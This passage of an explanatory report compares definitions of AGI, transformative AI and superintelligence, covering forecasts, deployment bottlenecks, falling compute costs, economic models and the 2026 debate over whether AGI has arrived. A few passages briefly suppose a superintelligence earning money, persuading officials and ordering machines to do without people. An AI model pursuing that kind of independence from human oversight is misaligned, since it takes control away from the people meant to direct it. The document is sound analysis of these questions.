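Narayanan thought Cotra's scenario unlikely because he believed AI has to learn many skills by doing real work in real organisations. He said he would change his mind if, for example, a company developed an ability such as driving or wedding planning mostly in the laboratory, or if a general-purpose assistant became reliable enough that many people wanted to use it. When Cotra asked about evidence from inside AI companies that AI was working at the level of a team leader, handling purchases and moving large sums of money, he said it would substantially change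 his views.

METR found that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and Anthropic estimates that Claude leads a growing share of the work. This matches Cotra's expectation that AI companies would feel large effects before most other employers, but people still supervise the work, so AI doesn't have the broad trust she described. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI begins to improve itself recursively.

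In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in *AI as Normal Technology* that their argument about slow diffusion applies to jobs, not to deliberate misuse. Someone who uses AI to attack computer systems doesn't need to retrain a workforce or wait for a new law. Kapoor and Narayanan's optimism about misuse depends instead on whether defenders can keep up with attackers. The journalist Derek Thompson accepts their view of the labour market but rejects their view of these dangers. His two positions are consistent, because AI could threaten a country's power grid years before it noticeably changed that country's unemployment rate.

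*AI is not normal technology* adds that gradual first effects wouldn't show that AI is like earlier technologies. Alexander agrees that progress could be continuous, but continuous progress can still become very fast if it is exponential.

### Bottlenecks that intelligence can't remove

Some delays would remain even if AI were brilliant and everyone wanted to use it. In their introduction to *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek summarise papers by economists who agreed to assume that such AI exists. One of these economists, Ben Jones, examines how physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption would limit the pace of innovation.

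A standard formula shows how strong this limit can be. If AI makes a share $p$ of a project $s$ times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Suppose a new drug takes three years to design and seven years to test and approve. AI that designed the drug instantly would reduce the total from ten years to seven, while AI that doubled the speed of every step would reduce it to five. This is why Jones finds that covering many tasks matters more than being superintelligent at a few.

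Organisations might also fail to use the intelligence they have. In another paper in the collection, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb treat powerful AI as a sudden supply of geniuses. Managers don't fully use these geniuses at first, because they have designed most workflows to avoid problems that only a genius could solve. The benefits grow as managers redesign those workflows, as factory owners had to for electricity.

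These bottlenecks affect some activities much more than others. Drug researchers have to wait for patients to recover or get worse, whereas an AI company with enough chips can test a software change the same afternoon. The delay between AI gaining an ability and society changing will therefore probably vary by field. AI research and cyberattacks could change within months, while medicine and construction take many years.

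### Why forecasts differ by decades

Even forecasts of ability alone vary greatly with the wording of the question. In the best-known example, a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, the forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

These answers are hard to reconcile, because an occupation is a collection of tasks, and a machine that did every task better than people could do every job. Sarma and colleagues give deployment as one explanation for the 69-year gap, but both survey questions asked about feasibility, not adoption. Their other explanation, framing, fits better. "Every task" may make people think of separate skills, while "full automation of labour" may make them picture a world that needs no nurses, judges or plumbers.

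The answers also changed a great deal in one year. In the 2022 survey, the medians were 2060 and 2164, so the first date moved 13 years earlier and the second 48 years earlier. Because the second date moved so far, the opinion behind it was probably not firm.

More recent figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute asked experts, members of the public, and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) about two milestones. The first was AI that succeeds 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The second was AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

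| Group | Eight-hour software tasks | Every mainly non-physical occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2030 | 2050 |
| Superforecasters | 2028 | 2047 |
| Public | 2037 | – |

The dates in the last column assume that the milestone comes this century, which superforecasters thought 80% likely. Experts and superforecasters differ by only two or three years on each milestone, but both place the two milestones about two decades apart. Much of the disagreement about whether AGI is near could therefore come from people having different milestones in mind.

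The software forecasts look cautious. When the institute asked for them, the best AI could do tasks of about 1.5 hours at 80% reliability, about 2.4 doublings short of eight hours. Sarma and colleagues report that time horizons at 50% reliability doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. If horizons at 80% reliability grow at the same pace, AI would pass eight hours in the second half of 2027. If they double every four months, it would pass eight hours in early 2027.

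The forecasts for all occupations deserve some suspicion for a different reason. Sarma and colleagues describe a pattern in which people tend to predict AGI about 15 to 25 years ahead, no matter when they are asked. In 2023, 2047 was 24 years away. In 2026, the medians of 2047 and 2050 are 21 and 24 years away. These forecasts fit the pattern closely, although the evidence for it is limited and people could be right to postpone the date.

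Online forecasts have shifted much more than the surveys. In 2020, the median forecast for AGI on Metaculus, a forecasting website, was about 2070. By early 2026, it was about 2033. Part of the difference again comes from the definitions. Metaculus needs a test that someone can check, such as a set of exams, and a narrower test is usually easier to pass.

### What happens when an ability gets cheap

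Society could change a great deal without AI learning to do anything new. Genewein and colleagues expect falling costs to turn the mental work that AI can already do into a standard commodity, with customers switching easily between suppliers. They call this "cognitive industrialization", comparing it to mechanical industrialization, which made goods cheap and standard by moving production from craftsmen to machines.

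If chips and software keep improving 1.5-fold and threefold a year, the cost of running a given AI workload falls by a factor of 4.5 each year, which Genewein and colleagues reduce to four to be cautious. If a workload costs $C_0$ now and its cost falls by a factor of $f$ each year, its cost after $t$ years is

$$C_t = \frac{C_0}{f^{\,t}}$$

The prices companies charge have fallen faster than this. Genewein and colleagues cite one estimate of five- to tenfold a year since 2023 and another of 13-fold. A workload that costs $1 billion today would become cheaper as follows:

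| Yearly fall in cost | After 3 years | After 6 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | $16 million | $244,000 | $950 |
| 10-fold | $1 million | $1,000 | 10 cents |
| 13-fold | $455,000 | $207 | Under 1 cent |

The faster rates give absurd results after ten years and are unlikely to last that long. They partly reflect price competition, which can't lower prices further once profit margins are gone. But even the slowest rate would change who can use an ability, because a small business can spend $244,000 on a project, while only a government or a very large company can spend $1 billion. If costs fell fourfold a year for only five more years, the price would still drop to about $1 million.

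AI has already done some of the work that would become cheap. It has translated a program of 500,000 lines from one programming language to another in under two weeks. It has also found nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system and drafted patches for them. If finding and patching flaws this way cost only a few dollars, criminals could buy the service too, and software companies everywhere would have to respond, even though AI's best performance would be no better than it is now.

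Genewein and colleagues give several reasons why the change might be smaller. Most useful work may require newer models that need far more computing power. In computer security, attackers and defenders would both use more AI as prices fell, so their total spending might not shrink. AI companies might also use their chips for research instead of serving customers. Tasks that still need people would also delay the rest.

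Low prices also don't remove the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. A hospital that can't legally let AI treat patients gains nothing from a cheaper AI doctor. But where cost is the main obstacle, falling prices could bring about the second of Sarma and colleagues' stages without further research breakthroughs. They also let new firms compete with organisations that are slow to reorganise.

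### Which change comes first?

The order of these changes affects how people should prepare. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) compares three illustrative paths.

| Path | What changes first | The world when AGI arrives | Useful preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden intelligence explosion | AI's own abilities, with little effect elsewhere | Much like today's | Automating safety research, planning a coordinated slowdown |
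| Broad economic change | Many industries and sciences speed up but still need people | Richer, with many people out of work and perhaps different groups in power | Rules for AI agents, keeping power balanced |
| Better collective reasoning | How people find information, make decisions and coordinate | Leaders can understand their situation better and cooperate more easily | Tools that people can rightly trust, ambitious plans for cooperation |

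On the third path, AI quietly becomes part of search engines, social media and government offices before it works as an independent agent. This could make new agreements possible. For example, two rival governments might both limit AI development if they trusted the same AI system to check that neither was cheating. But AI that shapes what everyone reads could also mislead people on a huge scale.

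Some of the disagreement about order comes from two questions that Sarma and colleagues distinguish: how fast AI's abilities improve and how fast society uses them. If abilities improve rapidly but society is slow to use them, the result is something like the sudden explosion, while gradual improvement with rapid use leads to broad economic change. Slow diffusion is not always reassuring, because if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about diffusion but wrong about how far AI can improve itself, the world will have had less practice with powerful AI when superintelligence arrives.

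There are two main reasons to prepare mostly for the sudden explosion. First, AI may improve too quickly for anything else to change beforehand. Second, preparation might do more good in that case, because few people would be working on the problem, the stakes would be extreme, and the world would still be familiar enough to plan for. If the first superintelligent systems were safe, they could also help with later problems, so people could leave many of those until then.

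Forethought doesn't find this convincing. Today's AI already seems close to being able to transform some parts of society, and technologies rarely improve in large jumps, so AI should cause a lot of change before it reaches AGI. Adoption could also be sudden once a product is good enough. As for doing more good, people outside the leading companies may have little influence over an explosion inside one of them.

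Forethought also points out that only people alive before the first transformation can influence how it goes. More people will be paying attention to the later ones, and AI may do much of the work of preparing for them. Forecasts of early changes are also likely to be more accurate. These are good reasons to give early changes more attention, but some preparations for later ones take years and can't wait.

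METR's findings at Anthropic, published 11 months after Forethought's essay, make the sudden explosion more plausible. They don't rule out the other paths, because faster research also produces better tools for businesses and public debate. Forethought argued that the explosion gets too much attention, partly because a world much like today's is easier to imagine than one that AI has already changed, but it never said that preparing for the explosion was clearly a mistake.

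People may also be able to change the order. Forethought suggests speeding up technologies that would help society handle later ones, such as coordination tools, and trying to avoid an explosion in an unprepared world. This would work only if the helpful tools didn't also speed up research towards superintelligence, but they might, because many would run on the same models.

Some measures would be useful whether AI changes the world suddenly or gradually. Cotra and Narayanan disagreed about how sudden the change would be, but both supported making AI companies more open about how they use AI internally. That information would matter most in a sudden explosion, when people outside the companies might otherwise have almost no warning.

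## Which stage of change goes with which definition of AGI or superintelligence?

No stage of change goes with exactly one definition, though some pairings are much closer than others. AI could transform society before anyone builds AGI, and someone could build AGI, or even superintelligence, while farms and power stations still depend on people.

An ability is necessary for a stage if the stage can't begin without it, and sufficient if the stage will follow once AI has it. Almost no ability is sufficient on its own. Companies also have to deploy the AI, it has to be cheap enough to run, and governments have to permit it. Physical work also requires machines that the AI can control.

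### Karnofsky's three conditions

Karnofsky linked abilities to effects explicitly in 2016. Alongside his short definition of transformative AI, he listed three kinds of AI that would quite likely cause a change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Any one of them would be enough:

- AI that could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that people later credit as the main cause of such a change.
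- AI that could do the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or behind more than half of world wages, unaided and at about the cost of human workers.
- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other AI-based technology that itself becomes the main cause of such a change.

Engineers could check only the second condition in advance. The first and third include the transformation itself, so nobody could be sure that AI had met them until the change was well under way.

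"Unaided" refers to what the AI could do alone, and people might still work with it. Karnofsky thought scientists and such AI might make faster progress together. Cotra's thresholds for a sector similarly depend on what AI would produce if the people left, whether or not anybody leaves.

The second condition uses the jobs of 2016, which are a fixed set, so it avoids Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that the set of valuable tasks keeps changing.

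AI can meet the second condition on wages without covering most jobs. Suppose an economy has 60 manual workers who earn $20,000 each and 40 office workers who earn $50,000 each. AI that can do all the office work covers only 40% of the jobs, but it covers $2 million of the $3.2 million in wages, or about 63%. It meets the condition because either measure is enough. The usual definitions of AGI leave out physical work, so AGI without robots might never cover most of the world's jobs, but it could still qualify on wages.

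*Pathways to AGI* describes the "Economic Turing Test" of Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. An AI agent passes if it does a job and the employer hires it without learning that it is an AI. Mann would call AI transformative once it could pass for 50% of jobs, weighted by money. His threshold is nearly the same as Karnofsky's, but it relies on an employer's decision instead of a judgement about what human-level work is. The test as described doesn't limit running costs, so an AI that used $1,000 of computing power an hour could pass while its employer paid an ordinary salary and its developer covered the loss.

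Karnofsky thought that AGI or superintelligence would likely meet his second condition, but he defined AGI demandingly, as a machine that could do any intellectual task a human can. Genewein and colleagues require only median human performance on most cognitive tasks, so a system could meet their definition and still be unable to do a task that many jobs depend on. A system that could do any desk job for $1,000 an hour would also be AGI without meeting the condition, because most people's work costs far less.

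### AI that automates science

In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021), Karnofsky described a kind of AI that could be transformative without being fully general. He called it PASTA, short for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". PASTA can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. It could be one system or a collection in which some AIs write papers, others check them for errors, and "manager" AIs divide up the work.

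Karnofsky didn't think AGI was necessary for this century to be the most important in history, because something as narrow as PASTA would be enough. Today's computers help people innovate, but some steps still need a person, and the human population grows slowly. PASTA could copy itself, so more ideas would lead to more PASTA systems, which would produce more ideas. This would restart the feedback loop that Davidson credits with speeding up growth for most of history.

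Karnofsky argues that PASTA could cause an explosion in science and technology even if it were only as good as people at making more PASTA systems. It wouldn't have to be smarter than people or redesign itself.

A system could be PASTA without being AGI, or the reverse. PASTA might be very bad at teaching children or running a restaurant, in which case it wouldn't be AGI. Whether AGI is sufficient for PASTA depends on which humans it has to match. A system that only matched the median adult, with no special training, might not advance any science, because the median adult can't. On DeepMind's 2023 scale, "Competent AGI" matches the median skilled adult, so it would be about as good as an ordinary working scientist. Millions of scientists at that level could probably speed up most fields.

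It is less clear how much physical work PASTA includes. In Karnofsky's example of how such an AI might learn, it downloads papers, takes notes, and writes designs and instructions for experiments. Somebody else would then have to carry out the experiments. That isn't a problem in mathematics, but in biology PASTA might design a thousand good experiments a day for a laboratory whose five technicians couldn't run them all. AI that automates only the thinking could therefore transform some sciences long before others.

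### Where transformative AI falls on DeepMind's scale

The research group Convergence Analysis suggests that the threshold for transformative AI plausibly corresponds to Competent AGI, the second of DeepMind's five levels. Its main reason is a remark in the DeepMind paper that this level "may precipitate rapid social change once achieved".

That is thin evidence for a link to anything as large as the industrial revolution, since social change can be rapid and still much smaller. Convergence Analysis also uses a lower bar than Karnofsky, defining transformative AI as AI that causes significant, irreversible changes broad enough to affect all of society, as electricity did. So the mapping is reasonable for a change the size of electricity, but it doesn't show that Competent AGI would be enough for a larger one.

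Convergence Analysis contrasts DeepMind's "Competent AGI" level with a benchmark from the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who suggests that AI will have revolutionised society when it has automated nearly all tasks. The two are hard to compare because "better than half of skilled adults" describes how well AI does a task, while "nearly all tasks" describes how many it does. AlphaGo, for example, outperformed practically everyone at Go but automated only that one activity. Competent AGI implies wide automation only because it has to perform that well on most cognitive tasks.

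Convergence Analysis also gives four examples of transformation without superintelligence or either of DeepMind's top two levels of AGI:

- AI automates a large fraction of today's tasks and causes mass unemployment.
- Narrow AI makes energy so abundant that poverty ends.
- A totalitarian state uses AI to defeat its rivals and stay in power.
- Someone uses advanced AI to make and spread a virus that kills nearly everyone.

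These examples support the claim that AI doesn't have to beat almost every expert at almost everything to change society. The first is weaker evidence that society could change without any AGI, because AI that could automate a large fraction of all tasks might well be Competent AGI. The energy example is stronger evidence, because the AI would need to be outstanding in only one field.

### Many AI services instead of one general system

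Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone go further and claim that even a change as radical as the industrial revolution might not require fully human-level AI. They expect such a change to come from AI that can do most economically relevant work. A single human-level system could do that, but so could many separate services together, even if none could do another's job.

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) explains how the services might come to cover so much. People do the AI research tasks that AI can't do yet. As AI improves, it will take over more human tasks, including these. AI services would then build other AI services. One might interpret a customer's request, another suggest designs, and others test the product and collect feedback. Drexler calls the result "comprehensive AI services".

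The parts can stay narrow. A translation service, for example, might need more knowledge of history and chemistry than any person has to translate well, but it only takes in text and returns text, and its task doesn't include working on its own design. The research process as a whole improves without any product improving itself. Drexler concludes that an intelligence explosion doesn't depend on an AGI agent, meaning a single general system that acts on goals of its own.

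He develops the idea in AI Prospects' *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, where he compares AI services to the organisations that get spacecraft to the Moon even though nobody in them understands everything. He thinks transformative AI will, in practice, mean a fast-growing capacity to design, build, deploy and adapt complex systems, and that people can also use this capacity to make better AI.

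Drexler's comprehensive AI services may not count as transformation without AGI. In his 2018 EA Global talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, he said that "comprehensive" serves the same purpose as "general" in AGI. He avoided the term AGI because people take it to mean an agent.

The answer therefore depends on what counts as one system. Suppose a company runs 10,000 services, each of which does one kind of task. None of them is AGI when tested alone. If the company adds a single window where customers can type any request, and a program that passes each request to the right service or has a new one built, a tester who judged the whole product would probably call it AGI. If people still had to choose the services and carry work between them, the collection wouldn't be AGI, although it might already have replaced most jobs.

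So Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone are right if AGI has to be a single system or agent. If a collection of systems can be AGI, their services scenario may describe AGI arriving as separate services. The cases that depend on one field, such as energy or submarine detection, are safer counterexamples because they aren't general whether the systems are counted individually or as a collection.

Recent history has partly supported Drexler's picture. Four years after his study, in a post also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, he thought the services model fitted reality quite well, though language models had developed very differently from anything he had anticipated. Companies do combine models into products with restricted roles. But one language model can translate, write code and answer legal questions, so radical change through thousands of narrow programs, with no general system among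 them, now seems less likely than it did in 2019.

### AGI in an unchanged society

The opposite counterexample is AGI that changes little. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) think this may already be happening. They cite work that classifies current models as AGI, and say that the economic effects beyond narrow uses such as coding have been disappointing because of slow adoption and the productivity J-curve.

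Growiec and colleagues define transformative AI as algorithms that would let machines do every economically valuable task better than people, with no human help. This is far more demanding than Karnofsky's second condition, which covers only the work behind most jobs or wages. Growiec and colleagues compare three scenarios. In the first, AI is a tool that makes each person more productive, but people remain essential. In the second, AI can do some essential tasks alone but not others. In the third, which they call transformative, AI can do all essential tasks alone.

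The world could stay in the second scenario long after AGI arrives, because AGI only has to do most cognitive tasks, while an economy needs all of its essential ones done. In the model of the first scenario, AI's share of income shrinks towards zero as AI improves, because AI is plentiful and human thinking is scarce. Almost all the income that doesn't go to the owners of machines therefore goes to human workers.

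Society might also choose to adopt AGI slowly. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) reports a finding by Acemoglu and Lensman that gradual adoption of a transformative technology can be best for society when its harms are uncertain and the people who adopt it don't bear all of them. A country that has AGI but still has an ordinary economy might therefore have sensibly chosen gradual adoption.

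Some definitions make AGI without transformation almost impossible. If AGI has to do most economically valuable work better and more cheaply than people, cost will not prevent its adoption. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* criticises such definitions for combining a claim about ability with the economics of deployment. It also mentions a threshold from forecasting, which requires AI to be able to automate more than 90% of the economic roles of 2025, whether or not anyone allows it to. Even that is hard to verify without deploying the AI. Adding more of these conditions to a definition ties AGI more closely to transformation, but means that the arrival of AGI gives less warning of it.

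### Superintelligence with too few machines

Superintelligence might seem able to transform the economy in any circumstances. Growiec and colleagues' model gives a way to test this. In one version, output $Y$ depends on physical capital $K$, which is mainly machines and buildings, and on thinking $S$, which people or AI can supply:

$$Y = \left(\alpha K^{\theta} + (1-\alpha)\,S^{\theta}\right)^{1/\theta}, \qquad \theta < 0$$

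Here $\alpha$ is the weight on machines, and $\theta$ measures how well thinking can make up for a lack of machines. The further $\theta$ is below zero, the less thinking can make up for that lack.

Suppose AI supplies unlimited thinking while the stock of machines stays the same. Because $\theta$ is negative, $S^{\theta}$ shrinks to zero, and output can't rise above

$$Y_{\max} = \alpha^{1/\theta} K$$

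Suppose $K$, $S$ and $Y$ all start at 1 and $\alpha$ is one half. If $\theta$ is −1, unlimited intelligence only doubles output. If $\theta$ is −0.5, output can grow fourfold, and if it is −0.1, about a thousandfold. Nobody knows which value would apply to superintelligence. Growiec and colleagues don't choose one because they designed the model to compare policies, not to predict quantities. Davidson and Hadshar guess that AI-directed workers could produce about ten times today's output, which falls between the last two results.

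The ceiling is temporary, because a superintelligence could help people build more machines and invent better ones. Growiec and colleagues expect machines to accumulate but remain the main bottleneck in a world with transformative AI. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* finds similar disagreement across economists' models of AGI. Some lead to explosive growth, while in others bottlenecks limit growth. Across one set of scenarios, wages rise, stagnate or collapse.

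Lee, writing in Asterisk, thought AI might be able to run a whole society, with people carrying out its instructions, a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost. This political change would make society as different from today's as a modern city is from a feudal village. But its mines and power stations might not have reached even adequacy by Cotra's measure, because they would produce nothing if the people left.

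Convergence Analysis argues that "adoption" is the wrong way to think about powerful AGI agents, since the pace of change would depend on what the agents wanted and could do. This is a good objection to treating machines, money and permission as separate from ability. A superintelligence might earn money, persuade officials, and order the machines it lacked. If it could, it would be enough to bring about the change after a delay, and the disagreement would be about how long the delay is.

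Cotra and Lee disagree about how soon superintelligent AI could do without people. Cotra can imagine superintelligent systems in a data centre directing laboratory research by people and robots until it produces tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee agrees that enough smart AI would probably find some way to do without people, but thinks it might take a new kind of technology and decades of development.

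### Does self-sufficient AI have to be superintelligent?

Some people define AGI by this stage. Planned Obsolescence notes that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has proposed a working definition of AGI similar to Cotra's definition of self-sufficient AI, but Cotra's milestone also depends on deployment.

Self-sufficiency doesn't seem to require superintelligence. Ordinary people already maintain human civilisation, though most of them could not explain how a chip works. A large enough population of AIs could presumably maintain itself too if each AI was as able as a typical skilled worker and had a body as good as a human one.

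That population would be self-sufficient, but it might not be superintelligent under Genewein and colleagues' definition. Taken together, the AIs might be numerous enough to qualify, since they would far outnumber the groups of experts in the definition. But a superintelligence also has to be superhuman at virtually everything people care about, and AIs that kept the mines and chip factories going could still be poor teachers and novelists.

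Cotra's requirement that the AIs keep going indefinitely makes this stage harder to classify, because they would eventually need new science. That would not necessarily take superintelligence, since human scientists also go beyond the existing frontier every year. The AIs could make discoveries slowly, as long as each one came before they ran out of whatever it replaced.

Something close to AGI is probably necessary for AIs to maintain and copy themselves with today's hardware, because they would have to do everything from mining to chipmaking and cope with problems that nobody had foreseen. They probably wouldn't need the abilities that matter only for dealing with people. Even AGI might not be necessary with different hardware, since bacteria maintain and copy themselves with no intelligence, and Cotra thinks that AI hardware might one day resemble them.

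Whether self-sufficient AI arrives before superintelligence depends on the route. If robots gradually take over industry, AI could become self-sufficient at around the level of human experts. Cotra expects it would then quickly train more capable successors, though she leaves this out of her definition to keep the threshold low. If AI instead becomes self-sufficient through self-copying biological machines, superintelligence probably has to come first, because people are far from inventing such machines.

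### When people no longer add anything

Genewein and colleagues rejected the "human obsolescence" definition of superintelligence, under which people add virtually nothing to what the AI can do alone. That definition is very close to Cotra's supremacy, the stage at which removing people raises output.

To compare them, let $d$ be what people add to the AI's output before anyone counts the cost of having them there. Let $c$ be that cost, which is the output lost to their wages and to waiting for them. Then

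$$\text{human obsolescence: } d \approx 0 \qquad\qquad \text{supremacy: } d < c$$

Both conditions hold if people add nothing and cost something. This will usually be true once AI is far enough ahead, so the two conditions nearly coincide.

Supremacy and obsolescence differ when people are either expensive or free. If a company's people add 5 units to an AI's 90, but their wages would buy enough AI to produce 10, the company has reached supremacy. Its people may not be obsolete, though, because a gain of more than 5% is probably too large to count as "virtually nothing". If the people are instead volunteers who cost nothing and always follow the AI's advice, like a chess player who copies a program's moves, removing them changes nothing. They are then obsolete even though the sector has not reached supremacy.

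The stages also differ in breadth, since supremacy applies to one sector at a time and human obsolescence has to cover virtually all kinds of thinking. In computer chess, for example, people had become a hindrance long before anyone could claim to have built a superintelligence.

The definitions and the stages differ most on physical work. An AI running in a data centre with no robots could make every human thinker redundant, but chip production would still fall to zero if people disappeared. That AI would meet the strictest definition of superintelligence, which covers only the quality of its thinking, and fail Cotra's lowest threshold for production.

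Genewein and colleagues' preferred definition of superintelligence is further from supremacy, because a system can outperform large groups of experts and still do better with their help. Meeting this definition doesn't guarantee supremacy even in a sector where all the work is thinking.

### The stages and definitions together

In the table, "expert-beating AI" means AI that outperforms the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and "superintelligence" follows Genewein and colleagues' preferred definition. "Sufficient" assumes that the AI is affordable and that people are allowed to use it. A dagger (†) marks a link that an author states. The other links are inferences from the definitions.

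| Stage | Median-human AGI | Expert-beating AI | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting change in one field, such as war | Not necessary†; probably sufficient | Not necessary†; probably sufficient | Not necessary†; probably sufficient |
| AI research reaches parity | Not strictly necessary; sufficient if copies are cheap and can learn | Not necessary†; probably sufficient | Not necessary; sufficient |
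| Change as large as the industrial revolution | Not necessary†; probably sufficient† | Not necessary; probably sufficient | Not necessary†; probably sufficient† |
| Self-sufficient AI | Close to necessary with today's hardware; not sufficient without machines† | Not necessary; not sufficient without machines† | Not necessary; not sufficient without machines† |
| Supremacy in AI production | Not sufficient | Close to necessary for industrial skills; not sufficient without machines | Perhaps not necessary; not sufficient without machines |

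Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone argue that wider use of AI that already existed when they wrote, such as surveillance systems and drone swarms, could irreversibly change policing or war. If they are right, none of the three columns is necessary for the first row.

The entries for AI research rest partly on Cotra's view, in Planned Obsolescence, that people will probably still do many important tasks better than AI when a sector first reaches parity. Parity therefore doesn't require AI that beats every expert. It may not require AGI either, because AI research uses a narrower range of abilities than AGI covers. A system that was excellent at code and experiments but couldn't follow a social conversation might be enough for parity. The ability to learn on the job would be harder to do without, since researchers have to build on recent results.

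In the last row, supremacy is more demanding than self-sufficiency because AI has to do more than keep itself running. If human engineers were still better at designing chip factories, it would be worth keeping them. So AI would have to match or beat experts at everything industry needs. It wouldn't have to outperform entire organisations, as long as it was cheaper than the people it replaced.

The most disputed entry in the table is the claim that AGI would probably be enough for a change as large as the industrial revolution. Karnofsky makes this claim, but with a stricter idea of AGI than the table uses. Genewein and colleagues allow that AGI could be no more important than the internet, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone note that some people may doubt whether even human-level AI could have such an effect by itself. Who is right depends on whether AGI can cut its own running costs and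 design the robots it needs. If it can, Karnofsky is probably right, and governments would have more power than anyone else to delay the change. If progress on either takes decades of human effort, AGI could be common long before the economy looks very different.

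## Has AGI or any stage of transformative AI arrived?

People disagree much more about whether AGI exists than about what today's AI can do. By December 2026, AI systems met the loosest definitions of AGI but not the strictest, and they had changed mathematics far more than the economy.

### The dispute over whether AGI exists

Dean Ball based his claim on his daily use of coding agents, mainly Claude Opus 4.5. He reports in Hyperdimensional's *Among the Agents* that in one month they automated his invoices, replicated three machine-learning papers and built a model that predicts American corn yields. He concluded that such agents meet "some definitions" of AGI and called them "infant AGI". It didn't bother him that the world was mostly unchanged, because he thinks people still have to work out what to do with AGI once they have it.

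Cotra replied that Opus 4.5 couldn't do a number of useful things that people do with their minds, such as running a vending machine at a profit. She attributed this to missing abilities, including learning on the job and flexible long-term memory, and doubted that better software around the model would make up for them. She still agreed that companies had built things that are "pretty general and pretty intelligent", but she tries to avoid the term AGI because it is so easy to water down.

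The academic argument began in February 2026 with a comment in *Nature*, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), which argues that it does. They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They think no single test can settle the matter, so they rely on accumulated evidence, as people do when they judge one another.

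Erika Johnson's summary for the University of California describes three tiers of evidence. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second is expert performance, such as gold medals at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few people ever make. Chen and colleagues judged that the best language models had reached the first two. In one Turing test, judges mistook GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, which was more often than they recognized the real humans.

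AI has arguably reached the third tier since then, at least in mathematics. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports that the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November.

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accuse Chen and colleagues of changing what AGI means. They argue that the term originally meant flexible, reliable competence in unfamiliar situations, and that high test scores are poor evidence of this because companies train their models on similar questions. They also say that current systems struggle with long tasks and depend on people to set up and check their work.

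They dismissed the mathematical results of the time, including solutions to several of Paul Erdős's problems, as clever recombinations of known techniques, and said some of those problems had stayed open because they were obscure. This part of their case is now out of date. The Riemann hypothesis was perhaps the best-known open problem in mathematics, and there was no existing solution to train a model on. Their point about long, messy work has held up better.

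Some critics think good results, however varied, could never be enough to show that a system is intelligent. In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin imagines an enormous look-up table that contains a suitable reply to anything someone might type. It would pass any typed test, yet nobody would call it intelligent. Maudlin concludes that how a system produces its answers also matters, and that it is reasonable to trust the same behaviour more in a person than in a computer.

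That is a serious objection to calling AI intelligent, but it matters little to whether AI is transformative. A look-up table that could do every accountant's job would put accountants out of work even if it didn't understand tax law.

Daniel Story points out a different problem in the same comments. Chen and colleagues define AGI by the tasks humans can do, but they call it biased towards humans to require a body, which critics say some of those tasks need. They could avoid this inconsistency by leaving physical tasks out of their definition, as Morris and colleagues do.

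The most extreme positions are that AGI has already arrived and that it is impossible. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, recalls that Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig announced in 2023 that AGI had arrived. Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, distinguishes generality from level of ability. In his view, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general, though barely articulate. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) maintains that AGI is impossible. It disputes the argument that a computer can do whatever a brain does because brains are physical systems and physical systems are computable. Refuting that argument would remove only one reason to think AGI is possible.

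### Disagreements about facts and about words

One way to tell whether people disagree about an AI's abilities or only about the word "AGI" is to ask both sides to predict what the AI will do on a task it hasn't tried yet. If their predictions match, they disagree only about the word.

Some questions are about how to define AGI, such as whether it needs a body, whether it matters how a system works inside, and how many failures to allow. But Cotra's claim about learning on the job is empirical. A company could test it by giving an AI three months of ordinary work and checking whether it made fewer mistakes in the last week than in the first.

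After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither defined AGI, and compares Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed over the years. One is ARC-AGI-3, in which an AI explores unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions and must work out the goal. In September, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that kept its earlier reasoning from one request to the next.

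People can accept both numbers and still disagree about Astra. Those who count the extra software as part of the system will say that Astra has practically mastered the test, while those who test the model in the standard way will say that it fails more than a third of it. This is the same disagreement as the one about Spiky's evening notes, but with real scores. ARC Prize, which runs the test, warns that even a perfect score wouldn't prove that a system is AGI.

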